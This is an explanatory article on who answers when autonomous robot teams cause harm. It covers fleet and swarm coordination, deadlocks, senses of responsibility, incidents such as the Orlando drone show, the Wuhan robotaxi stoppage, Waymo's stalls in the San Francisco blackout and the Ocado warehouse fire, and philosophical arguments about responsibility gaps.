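# Accountability for autonomous robot teams: who answers when collective machine behaviour causes harm

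## What is an autonomous robot team, and what does it mean to answer for one?

An autonomous robot team is two or more robots that move without a person steering each one and whose actions affect one another as they work. Examples include warehouse robots that carry shelves, one company's driverless taxis, and military drones that search an area together. To answer for such a team, or be accountable for it, means having to explain what happened when it caused harm and face consequences. After an accident with a single machine, an investigator can look for a fault in the machine or a mistake by its user. But a robot team can hurt someone even when every machine in it works properly, because the harm comes from how their actions combine.

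### How robots coordinate

In a fleet, a central system directs the robots. Amazon had put hundreds of thousands of robots into its warehouses by 2025. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes the warehouse floor as a map of fixed points joined by permitted moves, on which a central coordinator assigns tasks such as collecting a shelf at one point and unloading it at another. Central control can also cover the robots' routes. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) describes a working warehouse with 100 robots of mixed types. Every ten seconds, a scheduler reads the state of every robot, resolves new conflicts between their routes and authorises the paths they may drive. The robots completed about 30,000 tasks this way in several days. If two of them collided, an investigator could at least start from what the scheduler had authorised.

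Robots can also divide up work by negotiating among themselves, without a dispatcher. In a widely used method, the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm, each robot bids for a bundle of tasks that suit it, then exchanges messages with its neighbours until no two robots claim the same task. If two robots bid for the shelves in a far corner, for example, they use these messages to settle which one goes. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) extends the method to clusters of nearby tasks. A robot may claim a free cluster, take over part of one, or contest a cluster that another robot holds.

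A swarm has no central control. Each robot follows local rules, and the behaviour of the group comes out of their interactions. Alboraei, Groves and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Urgency-aware Robot Swarm Intralogistics using Smart IoT Tags*, built a small one in Bristol, with three robots and seven carriers (four-legged stands that hold goods) in an arena less than four metres square. A radio tag on each carrier broadcasts how urgent its load is, on a scale from 0 to 9. A robot wanders at random until it detects some carriers, gives each a score, drives under the one with the highest score, lifts it and takes it to the drop-off area. The score is

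s = u × (α + 9 × (1 − d/3.6))

where u is the urgency, d is the distance in metres (anything beyond 3.6 counts as 3.6) and α is a setting that gives urgency more weight. With α at 0.7, one of the values the team tried, a carrier of urgency 8 at 2.4 metres scores 29.6, and a carrier of urgency 3 at 0.4 metres scores 26.1. The robot therefore leaves the near one and fetches the urgent one. In trials with the real robots, the proportion of urgent items that arrived first rose to 0.64, from 0.41 when robots simply took the nearest carrier. Nobody had drawn up that delivery order. There was no task list and no scheduler, only three robots that each applied the formula to whatever was in range.

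Software for real sites can mix these methods. Open-RMF, a framework for managing fleets, has components for auctions, traffic coordination and scheduling, according to *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023). Researchers have never agreed on what a swarm is, according to Vega and Nowzari's *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025), which uses the drone light show as a test case. Engineers tend to call it a swarm because the drones succeed in forming the picture, while biologists and psychologists object because they care about how the drones formed it. If a central system sets the flight paths, the drones are a fleet, even if they look like a flock of birds.

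### How a group can fail when no robot does

The delivery order in the Bristol arena is an emergent behaviour, meaning a group behaviour that is not programmed into any single robot. It was useful there, but emergent behaviour can also do harm.

Two robots that need to go through the same fire exit might reach it at the same moment from different aisles. If both follow the sensible rule of stopping when another robot is close to the doorway and letting it pass, each will wait for the other and the exit will stay blocked. An inspector who tested either robot alone would find nothing wrong with it, because it would hit nothing and give way as its maker intended.

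Engineers call this a deadlock. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, list mutual yielding as one form and note that moves which are safe for each robot at the time can still lead the group into deadlock. Letting the robots back off and try again is not enough, because they can enter a livelock, in which they keep moving but never finish the job. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, gives the example of two storage machines that head for the same shelf, each retreat to make way, and repeat this indefinitely.

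Central control does not remove the problem either. Amazon Robotics reports that interactions among hundreds of robots in its warehouses cause congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves, even though a coordinator issues all the tasks. In a mild case of the same problem, Waymo's driverless taxis woke people in San Francisco in August 2024 by honking at one another at around four in the morning, as CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* reports. The company had recently added a feature that honks when another car reverses too close. The feature worked well in city traffic but went off repeatedly in a parking lot full of Waymos. Waymo said it "didn't quite anticipate" this and then changed the software.

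Someone could have prevented the blocked exit. If both robots had a rule that the one with the lower serial number goes first, the doorway would clear, but robots from different makers may not share that rule. Sinhmar and colleagues offer a method that needs neither a ranking nor messages between robots. Each robot keeps adjusting its speed to its neighbours' movements, and when a conflict becomes urgent, tiny differences in timing grow until the order of passage is clear. They prove that no deadlock or livelock occurs if sensing range, control settings and response times meet stated conditions.

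People can look for such failures in advance. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions for engineers to settle before they deploy a swarm. Hunt and Hauert ask separately whether a single robot can cause physical harm and whether the swarm's emergent behaviour can. One danger they name for a warehouse swarm is blocked exit routes. If robots blocked the exits during a fire, a company that had tested them only one at a time would find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

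### What is special about swarms

Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, name three features that set swarms apart from other robotic systems. One is that their designers deliberately design for emergence, which conventional engineering, including that of conventional multi-robot systems, treats as a bug to fix. This makes it harder to say what counts as a defect, because a swarm that is working as intended also behaves in ways that nobody programmed.

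The individual robots are also unusually autonomous. Each one chooses its next action based on what it senses nearby and perhaps on messages from its neighbours, although Winfield and colleagues insist that people must still monitor a swarm and be able to intervene. Finally, a swarm may have tens or thousands of robots, or millions in the case of medical nanorobots, which is too many for a person to follow one by one.

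When Winfield and colleagues wrote, they knew of no commercial swarm in use. They therefore work out their governance scheme for fictional swarms, and practical experience of accountability comes mostly from fleets. In one of their examples, neighbourhoods own small courier robots, which pass parcels from one community's robots to the next. Someone who trips over a robot may have no idea who owns it, a difficulty that has little to do with engineering. The proposed remedy is to put the owner's name and contact details on every robot.

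### Who may have to answer

The robots themselves are not candidates. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort the actors in an accident into AI systems, individual people and institutions, and they rule out legal or moral responsibility for the AI systems. No legal system treats an AI as a legal person, and a machine cannot choose not to act as it does. They mention swarms as a kind of actor that someone might add to the scheme later, but the same two objections would apply to a swarm. That leaves people and organisations, and for a robot team the usual ones are these:

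- The robot maker designs and builds the machines and specifies what they should do.
- The software supplier provides the programs that assign tasks or plan routes, if the maker does not.
- The integrator fits robots and software from different suppliers together into one working installation. It may be the only party with a reason to test them side by side.
- The operator is the organisation that deploys and runs the robots. It keeps the maps up to date and decides how many people watch the machines.
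- The site owner controls the building, with its aisles, racks and exits.
- The supervisor is the person who watches the robots at work and has authority to stop them. (Many authors call this person the operator.)

One company can hold several of these roles. Amazon runs its own warehouses and develops software to coordinate the robots in them, so an outsider knows where to complain. When six separate parties hold the six roles, each can say that another is responsible. Porter and colleagues would also consider regulators, certification bodies, and individual engineers and managers inside the companies as parties who might have to answer.

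### What "responsible" can mean

Calling one of these parties responsible can mean at least four things, and an argument about an accident quickly goes wrong if people use the word in different senses. Porter and colleagues distinguish these senses, building on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

A party may have caused the harm, and being one cause among many is enough. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal scholarship, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Both robots and storms can be causes in this sense.

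It is fair to ask a person to explain their reasons if they were a cause of the harm, could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result, even though those reasons may turn out to be good. An organisation can also owe an explanation simply because it ran the robots and holds the records.

To deserve blame, a person must meet all the conditions for having to give reasons and must also have fallen short of a duty, or of the care that people can expect from one another. Porter and colleagues use "accountability" only in this sense, which is narrower than the common use of the word to cover both explanation and consequences.

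A party can also answer for harm by owing compensation, which is a question of law. Under the ordinary rules of negligence, the injured person has to show that the other party breached a duty of care and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. But a party can owe money without deserving blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and strict liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

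All four senses concern a harm that has already happened. People also have responsibilities before anything goes wrong, such as keeping a map current, testing two robots together or watching a screen. Porter and colleagues call these role-responsibilities and propose standards for assigning them fairly. A duty should be clear and suited to the circumstances, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. Expecting a driver to take over instantly from an automated car fails these standards because it is not achievable.

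What people must answer for after an accident depends only partly on the duties they had before it. Someone who neglected a duty is not liable for an accident that the neglect did nothing to cause. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms that work with emergency crews, that if nobody assigned duties, blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the system when it failed.

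### The warehouse case

The following accident is invented. It brings most of these difficulties together in one place.

An aisle in a warehouse should have been closed to robots, but the operator had failed to update the map. Robot A and robot B, which came from different makers, both entered the aisle, where a worker was standing. While avoiding each other, each robot pushed against the same rack, and it fell on the worker. Either push alone would have toppled it. Both robots met their specifications. A supervisor who was watching 60 robots received an alarm and had 20 seconds to stop the two machines, but did not.

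Even the cause is hard to identify. Either robot's push alone would have brought down the rack, so the worker would not have been safe without A's push or without B's. Testing each robot this way seems to clear both. The test that Porter and colleagues recommend counts both pushes as causes, because each was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to bring down the rack. The outdated map was also a cause, because a correct one would have kept both robots out.

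Blame is clearest for the operator, which had a definite duty before the accident and neglected it. The makers have a good defence against the charge that a robot was faulty if their robots met their specifications. The worker would still not know whether anyone had tested A and B together in a narrow aisle, which is a question more for the integrator than for either maker. At least on paper, the supervisor had the authority and the time to stop the robots. The facts given do not show why the supervisor failed to act, and it would take evidence to establish whether someone watching 60 machines could have done so.

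The worker needs the same compensation whichever of these parties was careless. If the map had been correct, the aisle had been properly open, and the supervisor had received no alarm, the worker would have the same injury but far less reason to fault anyone's conduct. That case would come close to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

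## What has happened when groups of robots caused harm?

In the warehouse case, we know which robots pushed the rack, what was wrong with the map and how much time the supervisor had. After a real accident, someone has to find out these facts, and the company that ran the robots usually holds most of the evidence. Four accidents give some idea of how well people have managed this. A drone show in Florida badly injured a child, driverless taxis blocked roads in Wuhan and San Francisco, and a fire broke out in a London grocery warehouse after three robots collided.

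### The drone show at Lake Eola

On the evening of 21 December 2024, Sky Elements put on a holiday drone show for the city of Orlando in a downtown park at Lake Eola. It had laid out 500 UVify drones, each weighing about a kilogram, in a grid on a small peninsula. Software set their flight paths in advance, so they were a fleet, although the investigators call them a swarm.

In January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. According to the report, about five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi until all 500 drones appeared on the network, about five minutes before the show was due to start, and then restarted the whole fleet. Two drones still did not show as ready, so the crew removed them, armed the rest and began the countdown.

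The drones should have risen in even layers, but they shifted position and height and collided as they lit up and moved towards their places in the first picture. Many fell. One flew towards the audience, and a drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35's *Florida mom of boy hurt in Lake Eola drone show mishap* (2025) quotes his family as saying that he had open-heart surgery the next day.

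The pilot let the show go on. He told the investigators that pausing it involved several steps and that, given the flight paths, letting the remaining drones finish was safest for the audience. They finished without further trouble. An order to stop or land is usually the cautious choice with a single drone, but it can cause more collisions when hundreds are flying on crossing paths.

The explanation of what went wrong changed during the investigation. The preliminary report mentions that the crew never sent the drones a launch file containing the final flight paths, and that the show centre was "not completely aligned". The final findings, as WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports them, emphasise the centre point, which was about 5 metres from its intended location in the show software. As a result, the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed one another's paths during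 takeoff. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. It is not clear whether the other two were the ones the crew removed, in which case the missed update did no harm.

Two other errors affected where the show stood in relation to the crowd. Its heading was wrong by about 7 degrees, which brought it about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A turn of that size moves anything 150 metres from the pivot by about 18 metres. The geofence, a software boundary that the drones should not cross, was also set incorrectly. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced the buffer around it from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated his laptop, which still used the larger figure. The wrong centre helps to explain why the drones collided. The heading and geofence errors help to explain why people were within reach, since without them the drones might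 all have fallen into the lake.

None of these findings points to a broken drone. By contrast, a fault in one drone of the same model caused an accident three months later at a 540-drone show in Durham, England. The drone climbed to 196 metres, well outside its geofence, where its motors cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the area that the organisers had kept clear. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports that the operator, the software developers and the manufacturer all investigated and agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had disrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height. In Orlando, somebody who examined a single drone could have found that it had followed its instructions. To see the mistake, they would have had to compare those instructions with the other drones' instructions and with the layout on the ground.

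Such a comparison was possible because every drone recorded its flight data on a memory card. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones, and their cards went to the board's laboratory in Washington. The police recovered one more drone, and five that fell into the lake were never found. The board did not travel to the scene, and Sky Elements found the 7-degree rotation in its own review of the logs. It also took part in the investigation, as the board invites qualified parties to do. The company whose conduct was in question therefore gathered much of the evidence, but it does not seem to have protected itself by doing so, since the findings are unfavourable to it.

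The board found that the probable cause was the remote pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings before launch, so nobody caught the errors. Whether the pilot carries too much of the blame because he was nearest to the failure is a question about supervision in general. The company's remedies suggest that he lacked time as well as someone to check his work. They include longer preparation on site to reduce time pressure, and a chief pilot or second-in-command who verifies that the crew has completed every step.

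The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses drone pilots, also suspended a pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the Lake Eola show, according to its list of penalties for 2025 (FAA, 2026). The list gives neither the pilot's name nor the length of the suspension. The agency suspended the waiver under which Sky Elements flew its shows, but later issued one that let the company return to the Universal theme park in Orlando, as FOX 35's *Universal Orlando drones* reports. Sky Elements called the accident an isolated incident involving "actions outside the scope of our established operating procedures". That is hard to reconcile with the final findings, because the procedure that would have caught the errors did not exist. The company now requires two licensed pilots at each show to confirm the checks independently. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization*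 (2026) for the company names one individual as the "Responsible Person".

The boy's mother took a wider view of who should answer. In August 2025 she sued the city, Sky Elements, two UVify companies and SPH Engineering, the Latvian developer of the flight software, in the state circuit court in Orange County. ClickOrlando's *Mother of boy injured in downtown Orlando holiday drone show sues city* (2025) reports that she accuses every one of them of negligence and wants a jury trial. The complaint runs to 59 pages, and DroneDJ's *Mother sues Orlando after holiday drone show injures child* (2025) sets out its main claims:

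- The city did not vet the operator properly, although drones had failed at earlier Sky Elements shows, and it allowed a risky performance over a crowded park.
- Sky Elements relied on a single pilot for 500 drones and lacked adequate emergency shut-off procedures and trained spotters.
- UVify sold drones without reliable geofencing, backup position estimates or emergency termination.
- SPH Engineering's program lacked safeguards that could have stopped a drone from flying away.

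These are allegations, and the board's findings support the complaint about the lack of a second person checking much better than the claim that the drones were defective. DroneDJ also attributes a conclusion about "human error and insufficient redundancy" to the board's January 2025 preliminary report, but that report contains no such conclusion. There appears to be no public report of a verdict or settlement. It is also unclear how much the unsent launch file contributed, since it is prominent in the preliminary report but not in WDBO's account of the final findings.

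### The stalled robotaxis in Wuhan

Fifteen months later, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, in central China, began to receive calls about driverless taxis blocking the roads. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the police sent traffic and transport officials to the scene, along with staff from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Witnesses cited by TechNode (2026) said some of the cars had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing.

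Nobody has published an exact count of the cars involved. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) mentions a video in which a traffic officer spoke of at least 100 cars. Later Chinese press accounts put the number between 80 and 100.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes one passenger's account. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app kept showing the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Baidu later offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan (about three dollars) each.

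Within hours, the police issued a notice attributing the stoppage to a suspected system failure. They said nobody was hurt and the cause was under investigation. "System failure" could mean a mobile network outage, a crashed server at Baidu, a faulty software update or a fault in the cars themselves.

The press has been more specific. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops more likely came from a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system than from the driving software. In July, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking 100 days since the stoppage, stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform, triggering a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were, but it named no source for this. The article also describes several rear-end collisions in which other drivers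 could not avoid the stationary cars.

The explanation is plausible because it fits both the number of cars that stopped at about the same time and the message that passengers heard. But passengers would probably have heard the same message if the mobile network had been working and Baidu's own servers had crashed. The difference affects who should answer, since a telecoms company might share responsibility for a network failure, whereas Baidu alone would be responsible for a server failure. In either case, somebody decided in advance what a car should do when it loses contact, and stopping in a live traffic lane was a poor choice for an elevated expressway. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the side.

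Stopping may still be the right response when a single car has a fault. But the same safe stop endangers the city's traffic when dozens of cars do it at once, according to an analysis in the Chinese press reported by the Korean journalist 김 (2026) in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*. Baidu had some warning of this, because several of its cars had stalled in Wuhan in July 2024 and held up traffic.

On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said that an investigation was under way and the city would publish its findings. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese press article republished in September, reports that Apollo Go had not by then disclosed the cause or what it had fixed. The article also mentions no published findings from the city. Even so, the service had resumed carrying passengers in outlying districts of Wuhan in August, after a four-month stop.

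Baidu faced some consequences. It lost four months of business in one of its main cities, and within weeks of the stoppage China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. But no named person or company has had to explain publicly what happened. Since 18 August, the Apollo Go app has listed network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks that anyone who orders a ride is taken to accept. Even if a court upheld this clause, it could hardly bind the drivers who ran into the stationary cars, since they had not ordered a ride.

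### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis had blocked a city before, and the cause of that earlier incident is much better known. Fortune (2025) reports that a fire at a substation on 20 December 2025 cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop at junctions. Some stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

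Waymo published an explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), within three days. The company attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals, but it also described its own part. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can cross without help, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, but the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation and then a backlog.

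A backlog like this grows quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 12 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Requesting help is prudent for each car, and on an ordinary day a single car gets a prompt answer. The trouble came from many cars requesting help for the same reason at the same time, as Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, pointed out in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The same article recalls that city officials had recorded dozens of unexpected stops by autonomous vehicles before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Stalled cars were therefore a known problem, even if hundreds of stops in one day were new.

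As the blackout went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). It promised better emergency procedures and a software update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update should mean fewer stalled cars, but presumably a car will also sometimes cross where it would earlier have waited for a person to check. Waymo will have to answer for that decision too if it goes wrong.

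Regulators were slower to get numbers. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, opened a review. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles discussed emergency response with Waymo and its competitors and, according to CBT News, was working on rules for companies that operate fleets remotely. At a conference before the commission on 9 January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that he largely repeated the company's earlier statement.

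In its filing to the commission, Waymo counts 829 vehicles that operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), whose board questioned the company in March, gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Both cannot be counts of cars in the same area, and the larger figure is probably a count of stoppages. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, an average of about two for each of the 829 vehicles.

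For people who needed an ambulance or a fire engine, where the cars stopped mattered more than how many stopped. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Three obstructions may well be a "small number", as Waymo said, but 40 minutes is a very long time to wait for an ambulance. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and the city's first responders dealt with at least two of them. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the head of the city's emergency department complained at the March hearing that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the company.

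The city could not have established all this by itself. In comments to the commission, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA), writing also for the police, fire and emergency departments, concedes that the city's own records cannot give a comprehensive view of how the cars affected emergency response. The city had to combine Waymo's data on stoppages with the fire department's reports of three events. A stoppage log can show where a car stood and for how long, but not which ambulance took another route because of it, so the harm may be larger than anyone has recorded.

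### The warehouse fire at Erith

The oldest of the four cases is also the most like the invented accident. On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online supermarket Ocado used robots to collect groceries. A central system directs the robots' movements on a large grid. Ocado said the fire started when three robots crashed into each other, Bateman reports in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*.

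The fire brigade received the call at 12:42 and had the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters. About 800 staff had left the building before the brigade arrived, and no injuries were reported, but customers lost their orders. Ocado put the damage at less than 1 per cent of the grid and credited fire protection measures it had planned in advance.

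This precaution followed an earlier fire. In February 2019, a fault in a battery charging unit set fire to the plastic lid of a robot at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, and the building burned down over three days. Hampshire's fire service published a report seven months later. The public explanation for the Erith fire comes from the company. The brigade's record of that fire, last updated the morning after it began, lists the cause as still under investigation.

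Central software is supposed to stop robots on the grid from colliding, so either it sent them into each other's paths or at least one robot failed to follow its instructions, perhaps because a wheel jammed or a message arrived late. Ocado's statement and the brigade's record do not establish which of these happened, or how the impact led to a fire. It is therefore uncertain whether the group failed at Erith or two robots ran into a third that had a fault. Ocado develops its own warehouse technology and runs the site, so there was little doubt about which company to ask about the collision.

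### How the cases compare

At Lake Eola in Orlando and in San Francisco, and probably in Wuhan, each fleet's machines failed together because they all depended on one shared thing. In Orlando it was the show's settings, in San Francisco a pool of remote workers, and in Wuhan, if the press is right, a connection to the cloud. Adding machines to such a fleet does not make it safer, because a thousand cars that rely on one connection all lose it at once. To find the problem beforehand, a company would have to test the whole fleet while the shared part is failing, for example by cutting the connection to a hundred cars on a closed track.

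The accidents also differ in how much the public has learned about them. The most detailed account comes from Orlando, where an independent agency had the drones' memory cards and spent nearly 21 months on the case. In San Francisco the trigger was obvious, and the company had reason to answer the regulator's questions because it needed its permits. In Wuhan the company resumed work without a public explanation. The public may have learned more about Orlando because the drone show is the only one of the four accidents known to have caused a serious injury, but four cases are too few to show that. They are also not a fair sample, because all four became known through crowds, passengers or firefighters who saw them. A collision between warehouse robots that starts no fire may never become public.

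Orlando is the only case in which an individual is known to have been penalized, and there the law had already designated one person as the pilot in command. A robotaxi has no such person on board. In Wuhan and San Francisco, the questions went to the companies instead, which seems fairer to the staff on duty but doesn't show who inside the company chose how the cars would behave.

These cases provide little evidence about true swarms. The drones and warehouse robots followed central instructions, and although the robotaxis steer themselves, each company's cars depend on its central services. An investigator could therefore begin with a show file, a server log or a queue of requests. A swarm may have no such central record, and the investigator would then have to piece together the group's behaviour from the robots' separate records. Some of those records may be unavailable if robots are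 lost, as at Lake Eola, where five of the damaged drones were still missing when the investigation ended.

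## Can collective machine behaviour cause harm for which no one is to blame?

Investigators in Orlando found settings that somebody should have checked. The cause in Wuhan is still unclear, but someone had decided what a car should do when it lost contact. Philosophers worry about a harder case, in which nobody would be to blame even if all the facts were known. The warehouse accident would come close to this if the map had been correct and no alarm had sounded. Anyone who calls such an accident a responsibility gap rather than bad luck has to show both that somebody ought to be responsible and that nobody can be.

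### The argument for a gap

The best-known arguments concern machines that learn and weapons that choose their own targets. In outline, they run as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Once a machine learns or chooses for itself, its makers and users lack that control and foresight.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
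4. Some harms that such machines cause are therefore nobody's fault.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), uses a candle to explain how responsibility is normally assigned. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the ordinary way, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. With a more complicated machine, the manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and so transfers control and responsibility to the user.

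A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement, because its rules change after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Such machines learn by trial and error, so they will make some errors even if nobody programmed them badly.

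In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a pilotless aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow thinks that if the programmers had warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the commander would mean blaming someone for a decision they did not control, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves. He concludes that it is wrong to use these weapons, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death.

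Matthias and Sparrow disagree about when a responsibility gap arises. Matthias thinks it is enough that nobody could predict what the machine would do. Sparrow thinks that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who accepted the risk of a stray shell remains responsible. He thinks a gap arises only when machines really choose their own targets, which he thought the weapons of 2007 did not yet do. On his view, robots that follow rules for avoiding one another leave no gap, however surprising the result.

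Few people dispute that today's machines cannot deserve blame. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss explains that autonomy alone is not enough to make a system blameworthy. The system would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and she does not believe that current ones do. The serious disputes are about what the people involved could control and foresee.

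### What a group adds

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. So many government officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result (quoted in Braham and van Hees, *Voids or Fragmentation*, 2018). Longo describes how this can happen with an AI system such as a drone swarm, when each group involved gives a defence that could be true. The designers say that they built only an early framework, the data scientists that they chose the best metrics, and the testers that the system met its requirements. The managers say that they relied on expert advice, and the operators that the system acted on its own.

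Even when many people contributed to the harm, some of them may still be to blame. Three of these people may have been careless, but an investigator may lack the records to prove it. Or all of them may have been slightly careless, in which case each deserves a little blame.

Emergent behaviour is a harder problem, because it can make harm difficult to foresee even when no robot learns. The two robots that block a fire exit by giving way to each other follow fixed rules. Each maker knows its own robot's rule completely but not the other's. A site with ten models of robot has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three that might get in each other's way. No single maker can reasonably test them all, but an integrator with all ten models on one floor can test or simulate many of them, and so may be able to discover an outcome that no single designer could predict.

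### When nobody had a better option

Philosophers call it a responsibility void when several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees set three conditions for holding a person responsible. The person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Their conduct must have been a cause of the outcome, judged by the same test that Porter and colleagues recommend. And they must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

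Sometimes nobody meets the last condition. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say whether at the station or the café, and both places are equally likely. Whichever place each friend chooses, they have an even chance of missing the other. They go to different places, and neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better option.

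The makers of the robots at the fire exit could be in the same position. The exit clears only if one robot gives way and the other goes first. If both give way, they wait forever, and if both go first, they collide in the doorway. A maker who knows nothing about the other robot faces an even chance of trouble with either rule. If the two rules are the same, neither maker is responsible for the blocked exit. But this void disappears if the makers could simply have telephoned each other or adopted a common standard, because then they had a better option.

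Votes can also produce voids. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a committee that decides whether to interview a job candidate. It invites her only if a majority thinks that she meets each of three criteria. The members vote as follows:

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Will do her administrative duties? | Invite her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
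| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

In one example, a three-member committee votes on three criteria and invites a candidate if a majority finds that she meets each one. Each member thinks she fails a different criterion, so all three are against inviting her. Yet each criterion gets two votes in favour, and the committee invites her. The philosopher Philip Pettit concludes from cases like this that a group can make a decision for which no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any member could have voted no on all three criteria. Whatever the others do, that vote is at least as likely as any other to keep the candidate out, and sometimes more likely. If members may vote tactically, all three are therefore responsible for the invitation. If they must vote as they honestly think,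 they do not have that option, and no member is responsible.

Allowing tactical votes does not remove every void. In another of Duijf and Van De Putte's examples, three experts advise the government on a farm policy by voting on whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy only if the majority expects no inequality and gives the same answer to the other two questions. All three experts vote that there would be no inequality, that there would be a surplus, and that society does not need one, so the government rejects the policy.

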